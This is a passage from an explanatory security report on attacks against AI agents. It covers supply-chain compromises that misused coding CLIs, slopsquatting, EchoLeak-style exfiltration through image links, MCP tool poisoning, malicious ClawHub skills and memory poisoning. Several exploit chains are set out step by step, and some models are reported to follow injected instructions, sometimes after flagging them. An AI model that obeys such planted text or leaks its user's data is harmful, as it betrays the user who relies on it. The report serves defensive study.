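The next month, attackers used AI tools already on victims' computers. They stole the npm publishing token for Nx, a popular build tool, through a flaw in one of its automated jobs, and published malicious versions on 26 August 2025. These were available for four hours, according to Strumpflohner in *S1ngularity*. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, and Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call this one of the first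 documented supply chain attacks to misuse AI coding tools. As soon as someone installed the package, the malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It used them to search the computer for secrets, which it uploaded to public GitHub repositories. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports thousands of stolen credentials.

Nx is not an AI product, so this was mainly an attack carried out with AI. But each coding agent also became a confused deputy, because it used its owner's access on behalf of the malware. Nx responded by requiring manual approval for releases and adopting trusted publishing, under which the registry accepts new versions only from a named automated job. The job receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

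In May 2026 Nx was attacked again, and its account, Hsu (2026), in *Postmortem*, traces the attack from one company to the next:

1. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries. They had tampered with a shared cache, as in the attack Khan described at Cline, and taken a short-lived publishing credential from a running job.
2. Later that evening, an Nx contributor working on an unrelated project installed one of these versions, which was 77 minutes old. Within 74 seconds of starting, the malware had used the contributor's GitHub login.
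3. On 18 May the attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, Nx's extension for the VS Code editor, under the contributor's name. A maintainer noticed a routine notification email and withdrew the version from Microsoft's marketplace within 17 minutes of the upload. It remained on a second marketplace, Open VSX, for about 36 minutes.
4. A GitHub employee had installed it. GitHub's assessment in *Investigation update* (2026) was that the attackers had copied only internal repositories, and that their claim of about 3,800 was consistent with its findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identifies the extension as Nx Console.

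Microsoft counted 28 installations of the malicious version, while Nx's data showed about 6,000 activations. Hsu could not fully explain the difference, though one installation can produce many activations. According to The Hacker News (2026), the malware also collected Claude Code configuration files, along with passwords and keys. GitHub replaced its exposed secrets, including the key customers use to verify one of its products.

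Coding agents themselves remain a target. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It was available for about 11 hours under Anthropic's verified account, and Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension sent the attacker details of each computer and tried to open a remote connection to it. An Anthropic employee said someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic had not built. By 2 November, neither company had explained how. Cursor removed the extension, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace, but updating the extension did not remove what the malware had left on users' computers, according to anoni.net.

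### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can put many coding questions to a model, collect the nonexistent package names from its answers and register malicious packages under them. Anyone who later gets the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code, and a coding agent may install it before a person has seen the name.

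*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, on about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions each in April 2026. Churilov checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages that each model mentioned did not exist when the model named them. A 2024 study that used the same questions found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in Churilov's test, had a similar rate to the commercial models, but the lowest rate in the test was no lower than the lowest in 2024.

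All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to have tried this. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

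How often models invent packages depends heavily on the question. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found almost no invented packages when six models worked on 189 realistic tasks, so it had to add prompts that asked for made-up libraries to study the problem. Churilov also found lower rates for questions from real programmers than for questions written by a model. He did not test agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

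Looking up a package's name shows only that the package exists. A useful check has to establish whether the organisation trusts the package, which a list of approved packages can do. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to check package names as the model writes them, which can prevent the model from naming a package that does not exist, but the package does exist once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the wrong names produced by small models running on users' own computers already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

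### Security flaws in AI-written code

An agent can also write insecure code when nobody has misled it. Veracode, which sells tools for finding such flaws, tested 11 new models on 80 coding tasks for its July 2026 report. It reports that the models wrote code without a security flaw in 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in earlier testing. The best model, GPT-5.5, did so in 68% of tasks, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%.

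Newer models are no safer on average, and large models are barely safer than small ones. Large models passed 53% of the time and small ones 51%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026). The models passed only 15% of the time on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. Programmers have known for many years how to prevent this flaw.

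Extra reasoning before writing code may help models make it more secure. Digitalisation World's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models passed at least 70% of Veracode's tests, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason first, passed 52%. The article notes that OpenAI may also have trained the reasoning models on more examples of secure code. These older models did better than any of the new ones in the July test.

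These figures show that a company cannot assume its next model will write safer code, so it has to check the code whichever model it uses. They do not mean that 44% of all AI-written code is insecure, because the tasks were security tests. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) also specifies that its rates apply when the prompt contains no security guidance, so a developer who asks for secure code and has it scanned afterwards might get better results. The pass rates also do not show whether human programmers would do better on the same tasks.

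### A safer version of the same process

In a safer process, the triage agent can read issues and code and post a reply, but it has no shell and shares no cache with the release job. Coding agents install only approved packages, in exact versions whose hashes the project has recorded. A person reviews each change before merging it, using a scanner to look for common flaws. Publishing rights belong to a separate job that a second person has to approve. Most of these measures are deterministic controls, and each would have stopped at least one of the attacks above.

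| Measure | What it would have stopped |
|---|---|
| No secrets, shell or shared cache in jobs that read outsiders' text | The route from an issue to Cline's publishing tokens, and the TanStack attack |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The Amazon Q attacker's access to the repository, and the use of Cline's forgotten npm token |
| A second person's approval for every release | The malicious Nx Console release |
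| A one-day wait before installing new versions | The Nx contributor's infection, and nearly all installs of the malicious Nx, Cline, Nx Console and Claude Code releases |
| A list of approved packages | The package named in the Codex instruction file, and newly registered invented names |
| Compulsory review before merging | The malicious change to Amazon Q |

The rule about secrets has to cover everything a job can reach. Cline's triage job had no publishing tokens of its own, so a check of that job alone would have found little wrong. Review before merging can also come too late, because some automated jobs run an outsider's code as soon as the pull request arrives. The TanStack attackers used such a job, so they did not need anyone to accept their change.

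Approval also works only if it cannot be bypassed. Cline already required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but anyone with the npm token could publish directly. Trusted publishing removes such tokens but has other weaknesses. In October 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) described one in npm's version. The TanStack attackers published through TanStack's own release job, so their packages carried valid provenance, just as a signed model can contain a backdoor.

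A waiting period works against such packages because it does not depend on who published them. It gives other people time to find the malware, and the malicious Nx, Cline and Claude Code releases were all withdrawn within half a day. However, it also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception. Another option is to block the scripts that packages run during installation, which would have stopped the added program in Cline's release. But The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes malware that avoided such a block by running only when a program used the package.

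Nx already had several of these protections when the attackers returned in 2026. It required approval for releases of its main products, but not for Nx Console. The project where the contributor installed the TanStack package had set a seven-day waiting period, but it used an old version of the installation tool pnpm, which ignored the setting without a warning. Makers of these tools could prevent such gaps by making them secure by default. A marketplace could require a second approval for every release, and an installation tool could refuse to run if it does not recognise a security setting.

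## How tool access turns hidden text into harmful actions

Most of the attacks on software builds ended with a malicious package or a stolen token. An attacker who targets an office agent may need only a sentence in an email, and the harm it can do depends mainly on the agent's tools.

### The same sentence with and without a mailbox

Suppose a supplier's document contains a hidden instruction to find the latest contract and send it to a certain address. A user pastes the document into a chatbot that has no tools and asks for a summary. If the model follows the instruction, it may leave out the summary or falsely state that it has sent the contract. The chatbot cannot find or send a contract, so the user gets a bad answer and can ask again. That answer does real damage only if someone relies on it, as the recruiter might with the manipulated CV score.

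Now suppose the same instruction arrives in an email, and the user asks an email agent to summarise the day's messages. If the model follows the instruction, one tool call can find the contract in the mailbox and a second can email it to the attacker. The two cases may involve the same model and the same hidden sentence, and differ only in what the harness does with the model's output.

Microsoft (2025) similarly treats a reported prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend.

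Under the NCSC's rule from David C, the worst case equals giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. To apply it, a designer lists the tools and works out what a hostile stranger could do with each one, given the agent's permissions. For the email agent, the stranger could read every message, write to anyone in the user's name and perhaps delete the evidence. The designer need not estimate how persuasive the attacker's text will be or how well the model will resist it. The result is an upper limit, and many attacks will achieve less. This limit varies greatly between agents. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection with little effect in a tightly isolated agent could cause data theft or unauthorised changes in one with broad access to files and stored passwords.

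The rule works only if the list is complete, and some ways of sending data do not look like tools. For example, many chat windows display images from the web. Microsoft describes an attack in which injected text makes the model output an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. The user's browser sends the data to the attacker when it requests the image. Even a chatbot without tools could leak the user's conversation this way if its window loads such images.

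### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a name to the combination that makes theft possible. Willison, a programmer who also coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions:

- **Access to private data**, such as a mailbox or internal files.
- **Exposure to untrusted content**, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered.
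- **A way to communicate outwards** that could carry data to the attacker.

An attacker can steal data through an email agent only if the agent reads the attacker's instructions, has access to confidential data, and can send that data to the attacker. If the agent reads only messages from trusted senders, an outsider's instructions never reach the model. If it can open only a folder with nothing confidential in it, the instructions reach the model but there is nothing worth stealing. If it can write only to approved recipients, the model may find a secret and try to send it, but the message will not reach the attacker. In the last two cases, the theft fails even if the model follows every injected instruction.

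Each restriction has to be complete to prevent the theft. Limiting the agent to the past week's email only reduces the loss, and a trusted sender can no longer be trusted once somebody hijacks the account. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful. An agent that ignores strangers is of little use to a sales team, for example, and the Forum, which uses the same email example, warns deployers about this.

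Outward communication is especially hard to remove. Willison calls the ways to send data out "almost limitless", because any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link can carry data. Microsoft also describes covert channels. If an attacker can see whether an agent has used a certain tool, injected text can make the agent use that tool only if the answer to a question is "yes", which leaks one bit of information.

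A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The connector could read private repositories and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also create pull requests, which could make private material public.

Other harms need only one or two conditions.

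| Harm | Untrusted content | Access to private data | A way to reach the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing documents | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Deleting files | Needed | Needed, with permission to change them | Not needed |
| Making a payment | Needed | Not needed | Needed, in the form of a payment tool |
| Sending malicious links to colleagues | Needed | Not needed | Needed, in the form of a messaging tool |
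| Spoiling an answer | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Blocking every outgoing message therefore prevents theft but not deletion, and hiding all private data does not prevent payments. Messages carrying malicious links, a harm that Microsoft describes, would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's own account. Untrusted content is the only condition common to every row, and reading it is often the agent's main job.

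### Counting the routes

An attacker's instructions can enter through any untrusted source, and stolen data can leave through any outward channel. An agent with *m* untrusted sources and *n* outward channels therefore has *m* × *n* possible routes for data theft.

An assistant that reads incoming email, web pages and shared documents, and that can send email and load images, has three sources and two channels, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 routes. On one of them, instructions on a web page lead the assistant to send a document out by email. If the user then adds a connector to a chat service where outsiders can also write, the assistant can read and send messages there. The connector is therefore both a fourth source and a third channel, which raises the total to 4 × 3 = 12 routes.

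If a system has *m* sources and *n* outgoing channels, adding a connector that both reads and sends creates *m* + *n* + 1 new routes. Here, that makes six: two from the new source to the old channels, three from the old sources to the new channel, and one that goes in and out through the chat service itself. Someone who reviewed the connector alone would see only the last of these.

If a designer removes one of the three channels, 4 × 2 = 8 routes remain. Removing all three leaves no routes, however many sources the agent reads.

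The formula counts possible routes for theft but does not measure how likely theft is. Twelve routes do not make theft twice as likely as six, because some sources rarely contain an attack, some channels are better protected, and an attacker needs only one route that works. The formula also assumes that the agent has private data to steal and that text from every source can influence the use of every channel. It does not count deletion, which doesn't require a channel for sending data out.

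### How EchoLeak turned an email into a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office apps, including Word, Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open and adds the relevant ones to its context window. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending one email.

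Copilot seemed to lack the third condition. Only employees could use it, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, point out that it could not send email by itself. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how his team found another way out:

1. **The email arrives.** The attacker writes the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentions AI or Copilot. Microsoft's classifier, a model trained to detect injected instructions, lets the email through.
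2. **Copilot retrieves it.** The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and its search finds the email. To make this likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on common topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each section.
3. **The model writes the secret into a web address.** Following the instructions, it picks the most sensitive information in its context window and adds it to an address on the attacker's server. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
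4. **The browser requests the address.** The model presents the address as an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it as soon as the answer appears.
5. **A Microsoft service passes the data on.** The browser would load images only from a list of approved domains, which did not include the attacker's. It did include Teams, which had a service that fetched web addresses for users. The researchers had the image request go to Teams, which forwarded it to the attacker's server with the data inside.

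Another instruction, supposedly for compliance reasons, kept Copilot from naming the email as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed only what looked like a broken link or image.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but the employee did have to use Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that in Aim's demonstration the victim asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email. In one earlier version of the attack, the employee also had to click a link. In another, which used Microsoft's SharePoint service instead of Teams, the employee had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

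The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context window, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production AI system. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products. Ravia claims novelty more narrowly, saying that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or severely limited what data the attacker could take.

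#### Why the safeguards failed

The classifier was a probabilistic control, so it could not be expected to catch every attack. The link filter and the list of approved domains were deterministic controls, which guarantee that a system follows a rule but still depend on the designer to choose the right one. The code enforced both rules as written, but they failed because the filter did not cover some kinds of link and the list included a service that would forward a request to anyone.

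Reddy and Gujral propose an earlier safeguard that would stop Copilot from using email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. The attack would then fail whatever the email said, because Copilot would not process the untrusted text together with private data. But Copilot would also ignore genuine information from new customers and suppliers. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public accounts and did not test their proposals.

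#### What Microsoft repaired, and whether anyone exploited the flaw

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. The company tried a repair in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, told Goldman that this was very slow, partly because the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about a new kind of vulnerability. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

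According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and customers reportedly have options to restrict its use of outside messages. These changes close particular routes but do not enable the model to separate instructions from data. In an account of its defences published that July, Microsoft accepts that some injections will succeed and describes fixed rules that block known leaks through images and links. For some other actions, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it.

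There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak to steal real data. Microsoft stated that no customers were affected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the vulnerability, includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment three days after the flaw became public, and it was still in the record in November 2026. A victim would have had little to notice, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that no data was stolen. The conclusion depends mostly on the statement from Microsoft, which runs the servers and is best placed to check.

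Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the effects extend beyond Copilot itself.

### New ways out after each repair

In June 2025 Willison listed 17 reports of this kind of attack since April 2023, in products from ChatGPT to Slack. He wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel the attacker used to get data out. This stops the reported attack, but researchers keep finding other channels.

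A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the attack began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which contained a search request written by the attacker. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the search, found something in the mailbox, such as a security code, and wrote it into the address of an image.

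The data then left much as it had in EchoLeak. The browser could load images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing had a service that fetched images from other addresses, including the attacker's. Copilot had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as the model wrote it, had already requested the image. Microsoft's advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, describes the flaw as "fully mitigated", and The Next Web reports no evidence of malicious use.

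On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three ways to get data out: the address of an image, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The last got past a documented block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

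ReLeak was the work of researchers, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims. Cato knows of no affected customers, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

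Other companies have had the same trouble with lists of approved domains. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default can send web traffic only to certain domains. The list included the domain for Anthropic's API, and the security firm Prompt Armor found a way to send a user's files out through it. An approved list keeps data from leaking only if nothing on it will accept data from a stranger or pass it on. The companies approved their own services, presumably because they trusted them, but didn't rule out that outsiders could use them too.

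### How a minor tool can approve payments

Copilot leaked data that it was allowed to read. An agent that can also change records or spend money can harm its owner even if no data is stolen. The procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies shows how this could happen when an attacker takes over a minor tool.

The agent approves purchases and corresponds with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output.

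Suppose the minor tool looks up delivery dates. The organisation may have called it low-risk because it cannot pay anyone or open a contract by itself. But its results go into the procurement agent's context window, so an attacker who controls the tool can return a carefully worded request along with the date. If the model follows the request, it can change a contract or approve a payment with the agent's permissions. By David C's rule, the worst case for the delivery tool is therefore everything the procurement agent can do.

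Less access would have reduced the damage. An agent that corresponds with suppliers may need to read their contracts, but it does not need permission to rewrite them. If it could prepare payments but not approve them, the attacker could only create a draft payment, which a person could reject. The agencies' simpler examples of excess access are a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings, not just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

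The attack is also hard to detect afterwards. The log accurately shows that the procurement agent approved a payment with valid credentials and within its permissions. The attacker never used a stolen login, and nothing in the entry distinguishes this payment from one the organisation wanted. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of what the delivery tool returned just before the approval. Other agents may already have acted on the payment because they treat the procurement agent's decisions as reliable.

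## Outside tools, stored memory and other agents as entry points

The attacker in the procurement scenario takes over a tool the organisation already uses. An attacker can also publish a new tool and wait for someone to install it, plant text in an agent's memory, or mislead one agent so that others act on its output. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, covers each of these attacks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Compromised tools come under supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), planted memories under memory and context poisoning (ASI06), and forged messages between agents under insecure communication (ASI07). The entries overlap, and a single attack can involve several.

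### How an agent finds and calls an outside tool

MCP has become the usual way to connect agents to outside tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of over 400 million downloads a month for the software kits that developers use to build on it. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, and anyone can write one. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an agent with a weather tool works like this:

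1. The harness asks each server for its list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary prose, and a list of the inputs it needs, such as a city.
2. The harness puts this material into the context window with the user's question.
3. The model chooses a tool, and the harness sends the call to that tool's server.
4. The server returns a result, which the harness adds to the context window.

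The server's author controls all the text that arrives in steps 1 and 4. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three places where that text reaches the model and finds that common agent frameworks, the software kits for building a harness, pass it on unchecked.

| Text from the server's author | When the model uses it | How an attacker could misuse it |
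|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Choosing a tool | Add instructions about other tools |
| Descriptions of the inputs | Filling in the call | Ask for private data as a "required" input |
| Result | Deciding what to do next | Add instructions to a genuine answer |

The tool's description matters most because the model receives it before any work begins, even if the model never calls the tool. A hostile weather tool can therefore influence how the agent sends email. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this kind of attack "tool poisoning".

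Servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only, and some harnesses skip the confirmation step for tools with that label. The standard's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) stress that these labels are only hints, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. They add that most harnesses treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no further distinctions.

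### The WhatsApp demonstration

A week after naming tool poisoning, the security company Invariant Labs showed how little an initial approval can protect a user. In its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), an agent is connected to two MCP servers. One is legitimate and reads and sends the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belongs to the attacker and offers a random fact of the day.

1. **The user approves a harmless tool.** At installation, the description of the fact tool says only that it returns a fact.
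2. **The server changes the description.** The second time it starts, it returns a new description with hidden instructions. They direct the model to send any WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and to include the user's earlier chats. The agent's software does not tell the user about the change.
3. **The user asks the agent to send a message.** The model has the new description in its context window, so it fills in the WhatsApp call with the attacker's number and the chat history.
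4. **The user confirms the message.** The confirmation box shows an unfamiliar phone number and what looks like a short greeting. A long run of spaces pushes the stolen chats out of view to the right.
5. **The legitimate server sends it.** The agent never calls the attacker's tool.

The user had approved a tool description that no longer existed, and the tool appeared unrelated to WhatsApp. Isolating the attacker's server would not have helped, because the server only had to return text. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the messages, because the agent had the user's own access to them. The only remaining safeguard was the confirmation box, which relied on the user to check a raw phone number and scroll sideways.

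The researchers also ran a version with no malicious server, in which the attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, the model read the message and leaked the user's contacts. This took more work than the first attack. The researchers suggest that developers may train models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. They showed that both attacks work but did not measure how often.

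### Tools that change and tools with the same name

A harness could prevent the switch in step 2 by storing a hash of each approved description and asking the user to approve it again if it changes. But honest developers often change their tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Users who had to review every edit would see mostly harmless ones, and might soon approve them without reading. The hash also covers only the description, so a server could change what a tool does without changing its description.

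Outsiders have trouble spotting such changes too. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined 8,900 servers with more than one version in the MCP registry, a public directory. The registry keeps successive versions of a server's general description, software packages and web addresses, but not of its tool definitions. The specification says a server should notify the harness when its tools change, but an attacker's server can leave out the notification.

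Microsoft describes how the same trick could work in a company. A finance team connects an agent to its supplier records and to an outside service that checks bank details. An attacker later adds an instruction to the service's tool description, telling the agent to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each check. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, gets a correct answer, and has no sign that the summary has gone to the attacker. As in the procurement scenario, each step looks normal in a log. Microsoft advises reviewing a changed tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's standing instructions.

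Attackers can also exploit confusion between tool names. The MCP specification calls for unique tool names only within a single server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. If the harness does not tell them apart, a call meant for the trusted tool can send the user's query to the attacker's tool instead. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to each tool name, but warns against using the server's self-reported name, because another server can report the same one. Code can easily detect exact duplicates, but a check for them will miss near copies such as `send_mail` and `send_email`.

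### How often hostile descriptions work

Shaikh and Montaruli tried 45 attacks on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's interface. Each agent had one legitimate server and one malicious one, and the tools really ran. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded. About two thirds of these were counted as successes because the agent made the call the attacker wanted. In 12.1% of the successful attacks, the researchers' own server received the stolen secret, so fewer than 3% of all attacks ended in a confirmed theft, though some attacks had other goals.

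Attack success rates varied widely by model. They were 0.4% against Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway, so an agent that flags an attack may still carry it out.

The framework usually made very little difference to the success rate. Nine of the set-ups had success rates between 23% and 26%, and none had a defence designed for this attack. Pydantic AI had a lower rate of 16.6% because it happens to reject duplicate tool names. A simple scanner that looked for suspicious wording in descriptions rejected 20 of the 45 attacks, but also 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. The researchers reported the weakness to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

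These rates come from a fixed set of attacks in which the attacker already had a server installed. They are useful for comparing models and frameworks, but they do not measure how likely a typical user is to lose data.

#### Descriptions that sell the tool

A tool's author can also influence the model without hidden instructions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools and edited the description of one. When they added a sentence calling it the most effective tool and recommending its use whenever possible, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used it more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than eleven.

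Later models have the same weakness. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, added four kinds of praise to one of two tool descriptions and found that two small OpenAI models chose the praised tool about 43 percentage points more often. Praise sometimes led them to choose a tool that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low, such as a maximum file size smaller than the user's file, GPT-5.4-nano chose it 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised.

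An attacker could use sales text to get a malicious tool chosen over a legitimate one. A filter that looks for commands would miss it because it is ordinary advertising. Wang suggests that directories list each tool's limits in fixed fields and keep sales text away from the model. In the file-size tests, this raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Wang treats the results as provisional, and larger models may be harder to sway.

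### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers have already distributed harmful add-ons for agents on a large scale through a public marketplace. OpenClaw, the agent that someone secretly added to a Cline release in February 2026, runs on the user's computer. Its users can add skills (written instructions, often packaged with code) from a marketplace called ClawHub. At first, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

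On 1 February 2026, the security firm Koi Security reported an audit of all 2,857 skills on ClawHub (VPNCentral, *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*). The audit found 341 malicious skills, about 12% of the total. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 335 of them seemed to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Four days later, researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. These figures do not measure how many people were affected.

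A typical malicious skill was disguised as a cryptocurrency or productivity tool. Its instructions included a command to install software that the skill supposedly required, but the command downloaded a program that steals passwords and other data. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that the agent itself may run such a command, using its access to the user's files and accounts.

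OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) says that ClawHub approves skills VirusTotal rates harmless, adds warnings to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub also rescans all active skills daily, in case a harmless one changes, and has added a scanner called ClawScan.

The scans made publishing malware harder but did not stop it. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used the fake installation step from the original campaign, and one of those had passed ClawHub's automated checks. A third began with a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to read. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. In June, it announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills.

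Scanning also cannot catch harmful content that a publisher adds to an outside website after the scan, however good the scanner is. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes a campaign of 37 skills from one account that kept the harmful part on another website, outside ClawHub's control. One of the five skills that Unit 42 found, a financial adviser, fetched a list of products from its publisher's site each time someone used it. It instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the skill, so a daily scan would find the same file as the day before.

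### Memory that outlasts its source

A skill stays on the computer until someone removes it. Text that an agent reads only once can last just as long if the agent stores it in memory. Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences and past decisions, so that users do not have to repeat themselves. An attacker could plant a note in an email agent's memory like this:

1. The agent reads an email from the attacker while summarising the day's messages.
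2. Instructions in the email lead the model to save a note, for example that the user wants a certain address copied in on all tax matters.
3. The session ends and the harness clears the context window. The user may delete the email, but the note remains.
4. Weeks later, the user asks for help with a tax return. The harness finds the note and adds it to the new context window.
5. The model treats the note as the user's own preference and sends the tax details to the attacker.

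In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which a single crafted email can plant a memory in an agent. The memory has no effect until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as money, health or identity. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes a similar attack in which the agent stores the attacker's text without telling the user.

The delay makes the attack hard to spot in a review, because the three conditions for data theft don't have to be present at the same time. One session might read the email without having access to tax records, and a later session might open the records without reading any email. A designer who checked each session separately could conclude that both were safe. An investigator would also struggle to trace the leak unless the harness had recorded where every note came from.

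#### MemoryTrap

In 2026 Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, a way to take over the memory of the coding agent Claude Code. The attack began when a user asked the agent to set up a project from an untrusted repository. The agent offered to install the packages the project needed, and the user agreed. One package's installation script overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. It also changed a settings file so that the attacker's text would enter the context window before each of the user's prompts.

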